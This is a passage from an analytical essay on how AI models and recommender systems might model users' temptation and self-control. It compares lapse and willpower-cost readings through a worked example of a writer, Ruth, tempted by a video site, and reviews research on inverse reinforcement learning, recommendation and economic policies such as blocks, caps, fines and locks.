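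A walker who finds self-control effortful could take the detour for a different reason. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the willpower needed to pass the shop lowers the short route's value by 3, while the extra walking lowers the detour's value by 1. The short route is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the detour 10 − 1 = 9, so she takes the detour. If someone closed the long route, she would still walk past the shop, because 7 is better than the 4 she would get from a donut. The learner can't infer this because its model of a person has no term for the effort of self-control. It would infer that she feared giving in, that her route was noise, or that she was heading for some other restaurant and didn't know it was closed.

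Evans and colleagues' learner does correct the mistake it was designed to correct. In one test, a person went to the donut shop twice and the café once. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts, and treats the café visit as noise. Their learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. That is only slightly better than chance, but the figure rises if the learner assigns a low prior probability to very noisy choices.

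Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of Alice's and Beth's routes. Participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth. Since a person can avoid temptation either because they might lapse or because resisting takes effort, these ratings don't support a model of lapses over one with effort.

### The same detour, explained by effort

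*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) models people moving around a similar grid for the other reason. System 1 is fast and automatic, and system 2 is slow and deliberate. A person maximizes system 2's reward minus a penalty for overriding system 1, which is proportional to how much reward system 1 loses. For a single choice, this is the Gul-Pesendorfer model, where u is system 2's reward and v is system 1's reward multiplied by a strength ψ.

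In the paper's example, system 2 values a kale smoothie at 1 and a donut at −1, while system 1 values them at 0 and 1. The person chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, system 1 discounts its value more steeply than system 2 does. With the discount factors Peysakhovich uses later, 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit on ψ rises to 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 would therefore eat a donut today but order a smoothie for tomorrow.

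On the grid, people who start far enough from the donut walk around it to reach the smoothie. They stay well away from it if system 1 always expects to get the donut at the next opportunity, because each refusal then takes new effort. If system 1 expects system 2 to overrule it, they pass one step from the donut.

The learner uses 50 noisy routes and the true discount factors to estimate how much each system likes each snack. Peysakhovich found that a learner assuming the walkers are rational infers that they like donuts, because those who start close to one eat it. Such a learner might offer them more donuts. A learner with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 likes donuts. When the learner made the wrong assumption about what system 1 expects, it got the preferences right in only one of two cases.

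Much of this success depends on knowing the discount factors. When system 1 anticipates being overruled, a person's route maximises a weighted sum of the two systems' discounted rewards. If both systems discounted at the same rate, only the sum of their rewards would affect the route, and we again could not separate u from v using a choice log. A real assistant would have to estimate how quickly temptation fades with distance, and could easily get this wrong.

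This model assumes the willpower-cost reading. People give in when resisting would take more effort than it is worth, and they foresee with certainty when this will happen. They also make random errors, but they don't plan for them. The model therefore can't represent someone who takes a detour because they have a one-in-three chance of giving in. From the same detour, a learner using this model would infer a wish to save the effort of resisting, while the other learner would infer a fear of lapsing.

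### Three ways to respond to a change of mind

In Skalse and Abate's analysis, people again discount hyperbolically. The main example is a gym, where joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home has a reward of 0. When the discount parameter k is 1, the second reward in a sequence counts for half its value and the third for a third.

| Plan | Value before joining | Value after joining |
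|---|---|---|
| Go home without joining | 0 | |
| Join, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Join, exercise and enjoy the benefits | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | −16 + 15 = −1 |

Before joining a gym, a person's best plan is to join and exercise. After joining, going home looks better. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive person joins, planning to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home, so doesn't join.

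The −16 measures how unpleasant the exercise is, not the effort of self-control. The person would find the exercise just as unpleasant if they were locked in the gym, but they would need no self-control to stay because they couldn't leave.

None of the three types needs willpower to resist temptation. Suppose Ruth writes every afternoon with the video site open, and resisting it takes willpower. The resolute type would fit her log well, so a learning algorithm would infer that she follows her plans and gains nothing from blocking the site. If she then asked for a block, the algorithm would have to switch to the sophisticated type and infer that she would otherwise have given in.

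Skalse and Abate's theorems concern what a learner could find out from unlimited behaviour if it already knew the person's type, discounting and level of noise. Even then, people with different rewards can behave identically. Suppose two sophisticated people are deciding whether to join a gym. The first has the rewards above. The second finds exercise less unpleasant, at −2, but gets only 2 from it afterwards. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −2 + 1 = −1 to the second person, the same as to the first. Both would go home, so neither joins. Even their random errors would be equally frequent, because the options available in each situation have the same values for both.

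But their interests differ. Joining and exercising gives the first person a total undiscounted reward of 13 and the second −1. An assistant that encouraged both to exercise would help the first and harm the second, and it couldn't tell which was which however long it watched them at this gym.

Theorem 8 shows that cases like this exist whenever a person discounts in one way and we judge what is best for them using another. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but a different best course of action. The theorem guarantees this only in some environment, which might be a strange one. Theorem 9 extends the result to nearly all environments, namely those where the person's actions affect the chance of reaching some later situation, as long as the two kinds of discounting give different weight to the very next step.

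The ambiguity in Ruth's case is different because her full ranking of menus reveals u, and her behaviour with the site open can distinguish lapses from effort. In the gym example, behaviour doesn't distinguish the two people, but a request can help to. A contract that forces people to exercise would be worth 1 to the first person in advance and −1.33 to the second, so only the first would sign. Theorem 9 implies that other pairs of people would remain indistinguishable even if they were offered such a contract.

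### A user whose impulses take over

A recommender system's model of temptation directly affects which options it shows people. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that recommenders rely on behaviour that is a poor guide to users' second-order desires, meaning their desires about which desires to act on.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can mislead even a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. In the paper's model, a user consumes one item after another. After each item, with probability p, system 1 is hooked and the user continues automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of v̄ from each item while it is still interested, and it remains interested after each item with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth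 W elsewhere.

The value of visiting the platform is

**(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

and the average session lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items. In both expressions, the first part covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when the user has had enough but system 1 keeps going. Users stay away altogether if they expect a visit to make them worse off. With v̄ at 2 and W at 1, we get:

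| p | q | Average items watched | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |

If sessions grow from two items to three, a platform can't tell whether its users are better off, as in the last row, or worse off, as in the second row. If it keeps making its content harder to leave, sessions lengthen until users suddenly quit.

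This is a lapse model. When system 1 is not hooked, leaving takes no effort. Someone who watches two videos and then struggles to close the page gets the full value of the two videos, just as someone who closes it easily does.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms collect more than session lengths, for example by asking users how much they wanted to watch. If users wanted two items and watched three, the extra item implies that p is ½. But users who stop on time through effort would report no unwanted viewing, so the platform would estimate their p as zero even though they were tempted.

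The platform could also count how many users choose to add break reminders. If this number rises as sessions get longer, Kleinberg and colleagues would infer that the platform is gaining engagement at its users' expense. That seems reasonable on either reading, since people who find it more tiring to stop are worse off too. But a platform that used these requests to estimate p would overestimate how often people lose control.

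In a version of the model where users choose from several thumbnails, each thumbnail has its own chance of hooking system 1. If that chance is 10%, at least one thumbnail will hook the user 41% of the time when five are shown and 65% of the time when ten are shown. More thumbnails also make system 2 likelier to find something good, so the best number depends on the content. A platform that maximises viewing will tend to show too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions. In all these cases, a tempting thumbnail harms users only by hooking them or making them leave early for fear of getting hooked.

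### A recommender that accounts for temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, went further and designed a recommender for tempted users. Each item has an enrichment value and a temptation value, which correspond closely to u and v. A user chooses from the recommended items and one outside option, such as studying or gambling, and picks whatever has the highest choice score:

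**λu + (1 − λ)v**

The choice weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Ratings depend on a similar score that uses a feedback weight instead of λ. Anwar and colleagues assume that the feedback weight is larger than λ, because people usually think more carefully when they rate something than when they choose it. Ratings are therefore better evidence about u than choices are, and weaker evidence about v.

The system uses the items shown to each user, the user's choices, and their ratings. Its data show when someone chose an outside option but not which one, so it assumes that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution. It also needs a measure of how enriching those options are on average, which the platform could get from a short user survey. It then estimates each item's u and v for each user, along with the two weights, and selects what to recommend.

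The recommendation rule is greedy, meaning it doesn't plan ahead. In each round, it picks the item that leads to the highest expected u from whatever the user ends up consuming. Anwar and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal over many rounds if the platform knows everything except which outside option is available at the time.

For example, suppose λ is ½, so that the user picks the option with the highest u + v. The outside option is equally likely to be studying or gambling.

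| Option | u | v | u + v | Expected u if recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying (outside) | 10 | 0 | 10 | |
| Gambling (outside) | 0 | 8 | 8 | |
| Lecture | 7 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Science show | 5 | 4 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 |

The lecture is the platform's most enriching item, but the user never picks it. They study half the time and gamble the other half, for an average of 5. Cat videos keep them from gambling but also from studying. The science show is tempting enough that they choose it over gambling but not over studying, so the greedy rule recommends it.

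In simulations with 1,000 users, this method did better than recommending by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks alone. Anwar and colleagues then turned to MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people saw recommended, so the researchers treated each sampled rating as one round of viewing and simulated what a ratings-based recommender would have shown beforehand. They counted films outside their sample as outside options and assumed that the ratings reflect enrichment alone.

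A simulation of 50 rounds of viewing used the values estimated from these data. The paper's method gave simulated users more total enrichment than recommending by ratings or by clicks. This is encouraging for the recommendation rule, but the simulated viewers chose films exactly as the model assumes people do, so the test can't show whether real viewers behave this way or whether they find it tiring to resist a film.

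### What the recommender leaves out

Anwar and colleagues point out that an extra recommendation can do unlimited harm if it is bad for the user and tempting enough to be chosen. But their objective adds up only the u of what people consume, so a temptation that a user always resists counts as harmless.

Take Ruth's original values and a λ of ½. She then chooses exactly as in the Gul-Pesendorfer model, but the two models disagree about what she gains when the assistant hides the videos:

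| v of the videos | What she does if they stay | Gain from hiding them, counting only u | Gain in the Gul-Pesendorfer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Writes | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | Writes | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | Watches videos | 6 | 6 |

This recommender assumes the lapse reading, but leaves out the uncertainty about temptation that would explain Ruth's request. Its user is like one of Dekel and Lipman's possible later selves, who maximise v + A·u, with A fixed at λ/(1 − λ). If λ varied between afternoons so that A was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as in their proof, the same objective would match Ruth's ranking of menus without assuming that resisting temptation takes effort.

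The other repair is to add the missing cost. With Anwar and colleagues' choice rule, one version would value a round of consumption at

**u of the choice − θ × (1 − λ)/λ × (highest v on the menu − v of the choice)**

The fraction (1 − λ)/λ converts temptation into the same units as u. The new number θ measures how much of the temptation a person feels as effort. Setting θ = 0 gives Anwar and colleagues' objective, and θ = 1 gives the Gul-Pesendorfer model.

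The data that Anwar and colleagues use can't determine θ, because θ doesn't affect which option has the highest choice score. Two users who differ only in θ would therefore leave identical logs. Ratings, as the model defines them, don't help either, because they depend only on the item consumed and not on what else was available. To estimate θ, the designer would need ratings of the same activity with and without the temptation present, or requests to remove options along with how much users would give up to have them removed. If Ruth always writes but would give up 1.5 to have the site hidden, her θ is 0.5. If she sometimes lapses, the assistant must subtract the value of preventing those lapses from the amount she would give up before calculating θ.

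The effort of resisting temptation can change what the system should recommend. In the earlier example with θ = 1, the science show is worth only 3.5 on average. When the user could be gambling, choosing the show takes 4 in effort and leaves them with 1. When they could be studying, they study, but ignoring the show also takes 4 and leaves them with 6. The lecture tempts nobody, so it is still worth 5 and becomes the better recommendation, even though the user then gambles half the time. Many people would be uncomfortable with that conclusion, and acting on it without good evidence about θ would be reckless.

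The proof that the greedy rule is optimal would also need to change. In the proof, a set of recommendations is equivalent to its highest-scoring item, because the user will never choose the others. If resisting an item makes the user worse off, an item that nobody chooses can still lower the value of the set.

### Models from 2026

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of a rational user in another way. In its model, people make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. The algorithm observes their actions and estimates their rewards at each step. One version assumes that a person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero. The algorithm can then identify the best action almost as well as the person does by assuming that their latest action was the best one. In another version, people choose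 better options more often and their estimates of the rewards become accurate, so the algorithm can infer rewards from how often they choose each action.

Neither version suits a user with a lasting temptation. If Ruth watches videos half the time, year after year, her average loss stays at 3 per afternoon. The first version's estimate of what she prefers would change each time she changed activity. The second version would estimate that she values videos and writing equally.

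*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models people as planning only a limited distance ahead, which can vary with the situation. Its algorithm uses people's actions in simulated traffic to infer one reward function and, for each situation, the probabilities of different planning depths. It correctly predicted 65% of actions in a pedestrian task with 52 participants, compared with 55% for a standard method, and 72% in a driving task with 47 participants, compared with 63% for the standard method.

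Short-sightedness can look much like temptation, because someone who doesn't look far ahead will often take the nearer reward. The model's mixture of planning depths even resembles random lapses. But looking further ahead takes no effort in the model, and the people in it don't try to restrict their own later choices. Rawat and Rust's review does include models in which finding out about options takes mental effort, but turning down a tempting one doesn't.

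Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, come closer to addressing temptation. They cite Gul and Pesendorfer's model and divide preferences into layers of short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. In their proposal, which is more a mathematical sketch than a working algorithm, an assistant would infer these layers from a person's behaviour, feedback and language, and would have to keep the total conflict between them below a limit.

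Ruth's short-term wants and her goals favor different actions while the video site is open, even if she never gives in. Hiding the site might reduce this conflict, depending on how the assistant measures it, so a system of this kind could have a reason to remove a temptation she always resists. Anwar and colleagues' recommender has no such reason. But Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to measure conflict, and a high score wouldn't show whether Ruth was struggling or about to lapse.

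None of these algorithms represents both readings. Peysakhovich's model comes closest, since it penalizes effort and includes random errors, but it would also need to let people anticipate those errors when they plan. A designer could start from the random Gul-Pesendorfer model, which combines effort with uncertain lapses. The donut grid could supply suitable data, because a detour shows that a walker would rather not face the shop, and routes that start at its door show whether the walker can resist. Someone who detours around the shop, but walks straight past whenever they start beside it, is probably avoiding the effort of resisting.

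## When to remove, restrict or offer an option

If the assistant knows Ruth's full ranking of menus and has good reason to trust that ranking, it doesn't need to know why she asked for the block. Hiding the site gains her 3 under either explanation, minus any drawbacks.

The same goes for partial restrictions. Suppose the assistant caps her at twenty minutes of videos. A short session has a u of 9, because she can still write for most of the afternoon, and a v of ½. On the willpower-cost reading, resisting now takes away ½ instead of 3, so the menu is worth 9.5. On the lapse reading, she watches half the time and loses 1 when she does, so the menu is also worth 9.5. The cap raises the menu's value by 2.5 on either reading.

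The readings also agree that a partial block can do harm. Chandrasekher (2014), in *Temptation and Subjective Feasibility*, points out that in the Gul-Pesendorfer model, removing some temptations can hurt people who were giving in, because they may then struggle to resist what remains. Suppose the videos have a v of 7 and Ruth also has a game with a u of 0 and a v of 7. With everything available, she watches videos without a struggle, and the menu is worth 4. If the assistant hides only the videos, she writes every afternoon, but resisting the game takes 7 off the value of writing, so the menu is worth 3. On the lapse reading, hiding the videos means she plays the game on seven afternoons in ten, and the menu is also worth 3. An assistant that can't hide the game should therefore leave the videos available.

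The readings start to disagree when the assistant changes how Ruth behaves without changing her menu.

### Reminders and delays

Suppose the assistant shows Ruth her plan for the day at three o'clock, and this reminder halves any lapses. On the lapse reading, she then watches videos on one afternoon in four, so she gains 1.5. On the willpower-cost reading, she has no lapses, so she gains nothing from the reminder unless it makes the videos less tempting. If the interruption makes her worse off by ½, the assistant should send the reminder on the lapse reading but not on the willpower-cost reading.

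Weakening the temptation itself helps on both readings. If the assistant strips the thumbnails from the home page and the videos' v falls from 3 to 1.5, Ruth either resists with half the effort or lapses half as often. Either way, she gains 1.5. A clumsy reminder could strengthen the temptation. If mentioning the videos raised their v to 3.5, she would lose ½ on either reading.

Bernheim and Rangel favour policies that help people regulate themselves without making any choice compulsory, including both suppressing cues, for example by limiting advertising, and spreading counter-cues. *Harmful Addiction* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) describes a model by Bernheim and Rangel in which the brain switches at random between a cold state, where a person chooses well, and a hot state, where they lose control. The case for counter-cues seems stronger under this model, which is close to the lapse reading,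 than it would if people were resisting with effort. An assistant that doesn't know why Ruth asked would probably do better to start with the cues.

Friction works on both readings as long as she feels it at the moment of choice. Suppose waiting for the page to load annoys her enough to lower both the u and the v of the videos by 1. On the willpower-cost reading, resisting now takes 2 off the menu's value, leaving 8. On the lapse reading, she watches on two afternoons in seven and loses 7 each time, an average loss of 2, so the menu is again worth 8.

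### Fines, taxes and caps

A fine is a kind of friction that the user may not feel until later. Toussaert argues that if tempted people rarely give in, taxes and subsidies will achieve little, because they are meant to change what people consume. A cap can help even people who would have stayed below it. On the willpower-cost reading, Ruth is one of them, since she never watches videos but still gains 2.5 from the twenty-minute limit.

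Gul and Pesendorfer's paper on addiction makes a stronger claim. In their model, taking a drug makes it more tempting in the next period, and how tempting it is doesn't depend on its price. The government taxes the drug and returns the revenue to consumers as a fixed payment. They prove that such a tax never makes the consumer better off if the largest possible dose remains affordable:

1. The payment returns what the person spends on the tax, so they could have afforded the same consumption without it.
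2. The most tempting option is the same with or without the tax.
3. Without the tax, the person could therefore have had the same consumption with the same self-control costs. If they chose something else, they preferred it.

A stricter cap does make the person better off, provided that the drug is addictive and the person would ideally take none of it.

Ruth's case shows how a fine can leave a user worse off. Suppose the videos have a v of 7, so that she always watches them and her menu is worth 4. The assistant fines her 2 for each afternoon of videos, which lowers their u to 2 but leaves their v at 7. Their u + v is now 9, less than the report's 10, so she writes every afternoon, and the fine looks like a complete success in the log. But resisting the videos takes away 7 of the report's 10, so her menu is now worth only 3, down from 4.

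On the lapse reading, the outcome depends on what happens to the money. The fine makes her write on one afternoon in eight. If she loses the money for good, the menu is again worth 3. If the assistant instead returns the average fine to her as a fixed payment, whatever she does that day, she gets back 1.75 and her menu is worth 4.75, which is better than before the fine. On the willpower-cost reading she never pays a fine, so there is nothing to return. A refunded fine would therefore help her on the lapse reading and harm her on the willpower-cost reading. Dekel and Lipman's equivalence covers the fine, because a fine replaces one menu with another, but not a refund that depends on how often she lapses.

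All of this assumes that the fine leaves the temptation as strong as before. In *Temptation and Taxation*, Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2010) add Gul and Pesendorfer's preferences to a standard model of saving and reach the opposite conclusion about prices. In their model, when people are tempted to spend too soon, the best policy is to subsidise saving, because that makes giving in less attractive.

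Arvaniti and Sjögren (2023), in *Temptation in Consumption and Optimal Taxation*, find the same for a tax on a tempting good. In their model, a tempted person imagines buying more of the good than they really will, and would have to pay tax on all of it. The government can return enough money to offset the tax on what the person does buy. Their actual choice is then about as good as before, but the imagined binge is less appealing and so easier to resist.

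So the disagreement is largely about whether temptation responds to price. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that a tax can help in a more general version of their model, and they regard the question as empirical. If a fine of 1 lowered the v of Ruth's videos as well as their u, it would work like the wait and leave her 1 better off on both readings. Even then, a tax might do little for people with strong self-control. Toussaert cites results by Krusell and colleagues that investment subsidies work only when people usually give in to temptation.

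Gul and Pesendorfer look for evidence in opinion polls. Their model predicts that smokers will vote against higher cigarette taxes. Gruber and Kőszegi's model, in which a person's successive selves disagree, predicts that smokers will support a tax of at least $1 a pack. In a 2002 poll about raising Connecticut's tax by 61 cents, 66% of smokers were opposed and 32% in favour, while 78% of non-smokers were in favour. Gul and Pesendorfer note that some of the smokers in favour may simply have wanted a smaller budget deficit. The opposition is also hard to interpret, because smokers who wrongly expect to quit soon would see no benefit in the tax either.

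In *On the Feasibility of Market Solutions to Self-Control Problems*, Kőszegi (2005) finds that when people overconsume by their own standards, as in the lapse reading, the right prices can bring their consumption to the best level. An assistant that isn't sure which kind of user it has should prefer a cap to a fine. If Ruth insists on a fine, the assistant should probably show her the charge before the page loads, when it might make the videos less tempting, rather than on a bill at the end of the month.

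### Judging whether a block worked

Suppose a company tests blocking by comparing how often users write on afternoons with the site hidden and on afternoons with it open. If its users are like Ruth on the lapse reading, hiding the site raises the share of afternoons spent writing from 50% to 100%. If they are like her on the willpower-cost reading, the share is 100% in both cases, and the company may well drop the feature, even though users gain 3 from it, the same as on the lapse reading.

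Toussaert describes the same problem with smoking bans. Analysts often estimate the benefit of a ban from behaviour, for example by multiplying the number of failed attempts to quit by the harm to health and financial cost of each. This leaves out former smokers who find it easier to stay off cigarettes when nobody around them is smoking. Asking people in advance what a ban would be worth to them could capture this benefit, but people answer hypothetical questions unreliably, some can't afford to pay what the ban is worth to them, and some don't realise they need it.

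A restriction can even increase the behaviour it limits. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, lowering a cap that a drug user hasn't reached makes the person take more of the drug, but still leaves them better off. Taking the drug today makes tomorrow's temptation harder to resist, and this does less damage when a lower cap leaves less to resist tomorrow.

Cheaper rehabilitation has a similar effect. People who can now afford a clinic take more of the drug just before they enter, because they won't have to resist it once inside. If Ruth finds video sites habit-forming and knows that the assistant will hide them tomorrow, she might watch more today. A company that compared her viewing before and after the block would overestimate how much the block reduced it.

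Asking users later how they feel is also only a partial solution. Gul and Pesendorfer discuss Gruber and Mullainathan's finding that smokers were happier after cigarette taxes went up. They compare this to a compulsory operation that is very painful and has a small benefit. People surveyed some time afterwards would be happier, because the pain is over and the benefit remains, but the operation may not have been worth it. Similarly, if a fine makes Ruth write all afternoon at a cost of 7, she may be pleased in the evening that the report is finished. The assistant should ask about the whole afternoon, including how hard it was.

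### Offering a substitute

Instead of blocking anything, an assistant might offer Ruth something better than the videos. Suppose it suggests a documentary on her report's subject, with a u of 8 and a v of 1.5.

| Menu | Willpower-cost reading | Lapse reading | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report and videos | Always writes, at a cost of 3 | Videos 50%, report 50% | 7 |
| Report, videos and documentary | Always writes, at a cost of 3 | Videos 37.5%, documentary 37.5%, report 25% | 7 |
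| Report and documentary | Always writes, at a cost of 1.5 | Documentary 75%, report 25% | 8.5 |
| Report only | Always writes, at no cost | Always writes | 10 |

As with the short clip earlier, adding the documentary beside the videos changes what she does on the lapse reading, but not the value of the menu. A company that tracked her video sessions would see them fall by a quarter and might consider the change a success, even though her writing would fall by half.

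Replacing the videos with the documentary raises the menu's value to 8.5, but she would be better off still if the assistant hid the videos and offered nothing in their place. A replacement makes sense mainly if she won't accept a block without one, or if she needs a break for reasons these numbers don't reflect.

A substitute can help even if the videos stay available. Under the Gul-Pesendorfer formula, a new option that is no more tempting than the videos adds value only if its u + v is higher than the report's 10. A short walk with a u of 9 and a v of 2 would qualify. On the willpower-cost reading, Ruth would take the walk every afternoon, and resisting the videos would reduce the value by only 1. On the lapse reading, she would walk on four afternoons in five and watch videos on the fifth. The menu is worth 8 on both readings. The assistant should therefore look for something she would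 choose over both the report and the videos on an ordinary afternoon, even if she were good at resisting.

A substitute that tempts her more than the long videos can make things worse. A series of funny clips with a u of 5 and a v of 4 would reduce the menu's value to 6, even though she thinks the clips are a slightly better use of her time than the videos.

Some people may respond to a middle option in ways that neither reading allows. Chandrasekher describes someone choosing among a healthy, slightly sweet snack, a salty snack and a decadently sweet one, who judges them best to worst in that order. The person takes the decadent snack when offered only the two sweet ones, the salty snack when offered all three, and the healthy snack when offered only the healthy and salty ones.

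In Chandrasekher's model, people can commit to a category but not to a particular item within it. Someone who decides on something sweet will end up with the most harmful sweet thing available, so they decide on something salty, a smaller indulgence that protects them from the larger one. In another of his examples, the middle option does harm, and the person would be better off if either temptation were removed.

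The assistant could learn which kind of person Ruth is by hiding the videos and seeing whether she still watches the documentary. If she was using it as a compromise, as with the salty snack, we would expect her to go back to writing. On the lapse reading, we would expect her to watch it twice as often. On the willpower-cost reading, she would never watch it.

### When a seller designs the menu

Sellers can use a compromise option against naive buyers. In *Contract Design with Costly Convex Self-Control*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozdenoren (2019) work out the most profitable contract for a monopolist whose naive customers find each extra bit of self-control harder than the last. The contract has three options: a sensible one that persuades the customer to sign, a very tempting one that nobody buys, and a compromise between them that the customer ends up choosing.

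Suppose a video service offers three plans, and we measure u and v in dollars. The most tempting plan is the one with the highest v minus price. We assume that the effort of choosing a plan is the square of the amount by which its v minus price falls below that highest value, divided by nine.

| Plan | u | v | Price | u − price | v − price | Effort | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
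| Standard | 8 | 14 | 11 | −3 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Unlimited | 8 | 18 | 12 | −4 | 6 | 0 | −4 |

A naive customer signs up expecting to choose the limited plan and break even. Once they sign up, all three plans are equally good overall, so if the service takes a cent off the standard plan, they will choose that one. They pay $11 for something they think is worth $8, and also find the choice unpleasant.

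This depends on the unlimited plan. Without it, the standard plan would be the most tempting, and turning it down would take an effort of only 1, so the customer would choose the limited plan. The service could then sell the standard plan only at about $9.88 or less.

Masatlioglu and colleagues find that the three-option contract always earns more than the best two-option one if effort rises in this way. In a version where effort becomes much harder beyond a certain point, slightly more willpower may not help the customer at all. Naivety hurts the customer however much willpower they have.

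An assistant that shops for such a user should hide the unlimited plan. It can't learn this from sales records, since nobody buys that plan, and a naive user won't ask for the plan to be hidden. The assistant must also work for the user, because one that works for the seller could use the same calculation to decide which tempting option to add.

### Locks that Ruth can undo

The assistant could also offer Ruth a lock and let her decide whether to use it. If she turns it on at noon and can't undo it until six, it has the same effect as hiding the site. If she can undo it with one click, the videos are still on her menu at three o'clock, and the menu is worth 7 on both readings. Between these extremes, the lock is worth as much as the trouble of undoing it, up to 3, if she feels that trouble when she is tempted.

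The timing of the offer also matters. Suppose the assistant offers the lock only at three, when her level of temptation is already fixed for the rest of the afternoon. On the lapse reading, she will turn the lock on only if she was going to write anyway, so it does nothing for her. On the willpower-cost reading, she might turn it on to save herself three more hours of resisting.

A lock can be useful even if it isn't permanent. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that patients can leave a voluntary rehabilitation clinic whenever they like but can't take the drug immediately while they are there. Some programmes use naltrexone, a medication that blocks the euphoric effects of opioids for up to three days after the last dose. A lock that takes an hour to cancel could help Ruth in a similar way if videos an hour away tempt her much less than videos one click away.

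Gul and Pesendorfer's model also predicts how people will use such locks over time. If rehabilitation costs too much, people never enter. If it is very cheap, they enter and stay. In between, their drug use climbs until they enter, stay for one period, leave and start again. So an assistant shouldn't assume that a user who keeps turning a lock on and off is confused or insincere. The lock may have a drawback that is worth accepting only when the temptation has grown strong. Reducing that drawback would help such a user, even if they watched more videos just before each lock began.

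### When Ruth sometimes needs the site

The calculations in this section have so far left out afternoons when Ruth really needs the videos. As an added assumption, suppose she needs them one afternoon in five, nobody can tell in advance which afternoon it will be, and hiding the site on that day costs her an amount L. On the other four afternoons, hiding it gains her 3 as before. The average gain is

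**0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × L**

which is positive as long as L is below 12. This threshold comes from her ranking of menus on ordinary afternoons, so it is the same on both readings.

If the assistant has only a log and her advance judgement of the options, it knows only lower and upper bounds on the gain, so the threshold is uncertain too.

| What she does on ordinary afternoons | Gain from hiding the site on those afternoons | Hiding pays if L is below |
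|---|---|---|
| Never watches | Between 0 and just under 6 | A threshold between 0 and 24 |
| Watches half the time | Between 3 and just under 6 | A threshold between 12 and 24 |
| Always watches | 6 | 24 |

For a user who always resists, the lapse reading puts the threshold at 0, so the assistant should never hide the site. But if resisting is nearly unbearable, hiding it would be right even if L were 20, and the log would be the same. Hiding the site from every such user would inconvenience many people who feel no temptation, so it seems better to leave it open and ask users what they would give up to have it hidden. One answer would narrow the range more than another year of browsing history.

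A cap can avoid much of this problem. Arvaniti and Sjögren describe work by Amador and colleagues on people who are tempted to spend but sometimes have good reasons to. In that setting, the best policy always includes a minimum rate of saving, which prevents the worst overspending and leaves some freedom above the minimum. The twenty-minute limit works similarly for Ruth. She gains 2.5 on ordinary afternoons, and if twenty minutes is enough for the videos she needs, she loses nothing on the others. Her average gain is then 2, which is better than hiding the site whenever L is more than 2. This also holds on both readings.

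### Whether effort counts, and which self decides

A block is worth 3 under both readings only if Ruth's effort counts as a loss. Someone who cares only about how she spends her afternoons would value the block at 3 if she lapses and at nothing if she resists.

Gul and Pesendorfer would count the effort, because they judge how well off people are by what they choose. If Ruth chooses the menu without the videos, she is better off with it, whatever she would have done otherwise. This seems right both to people who measure welfare methodically and to ordinary users. People pay to avoid tiring journeys they could have made, and we don't consider the money wasted just because they would have arrived anyway.

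In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of addiction, temptation depends on what a person has consumed, not on how hard they tried to resist. So an afternoon with the site hidden has the same effect on her later temptation as an afternoon of resisting it, and hiding it every day wouldn't leave her weaker. If resisting built up willpower, though, daily blocks would deprive her of practice, and these calculations leave out that harm.

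A separate dispute concerns why Ruth's judgement at noon should prevail over her wishes at three. Rasmusen (2012) describes a common argument that vices should be taxed or banned because they make people happy now and more unhappy later. Gruber and Kőszegi formalise it by treating a smoker as a series of selves who affect one another. On this view, each self has its own interests, and the government protects some selves from others.

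Gul and Pesendorfer reply with a story about a smoker who decides to quit and throws away his last pack. The next day he visits a friend, who offers him a cigarette, and he accepts. When the friend's spouse objects, the friend says that it was yesterday's self who wanted to quit, and that a different self came to visit today. Most people would find this a poor excuse. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that the smoker is one person, that the offer harmed him, and that his accepting the cigarette shows only that refusing had become too hard.

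A referee objected that Odysseus, tied to the mast, begged his crew to untie him and would presumably have been happier at that moment if they had. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that surgery hurts too, and that we can't judge from the pain whether the patient should have had it. Defenders of multiple selves answer the smoking story by saying that the cigarette harms the smoker's future selves. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that the offer would then be just as wrong if he had never tried to quit, whereas they think it is wrong because he tried to quit.

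For Ruth, this second dispute matters mainly on the lapse reading, where hiding the site overrules her three o'clock choice on half of her afternoons. If she would have written anyway, hiding it takes away nothing she would have chosen then. Someone who gives both selves a say would want to know how much the later self loses, but Ruth's requests can't show this. Dekel and Lipman note that only a later self's choices matter in the random Strotz model, so doubling all of that self's utilities would change nothing.

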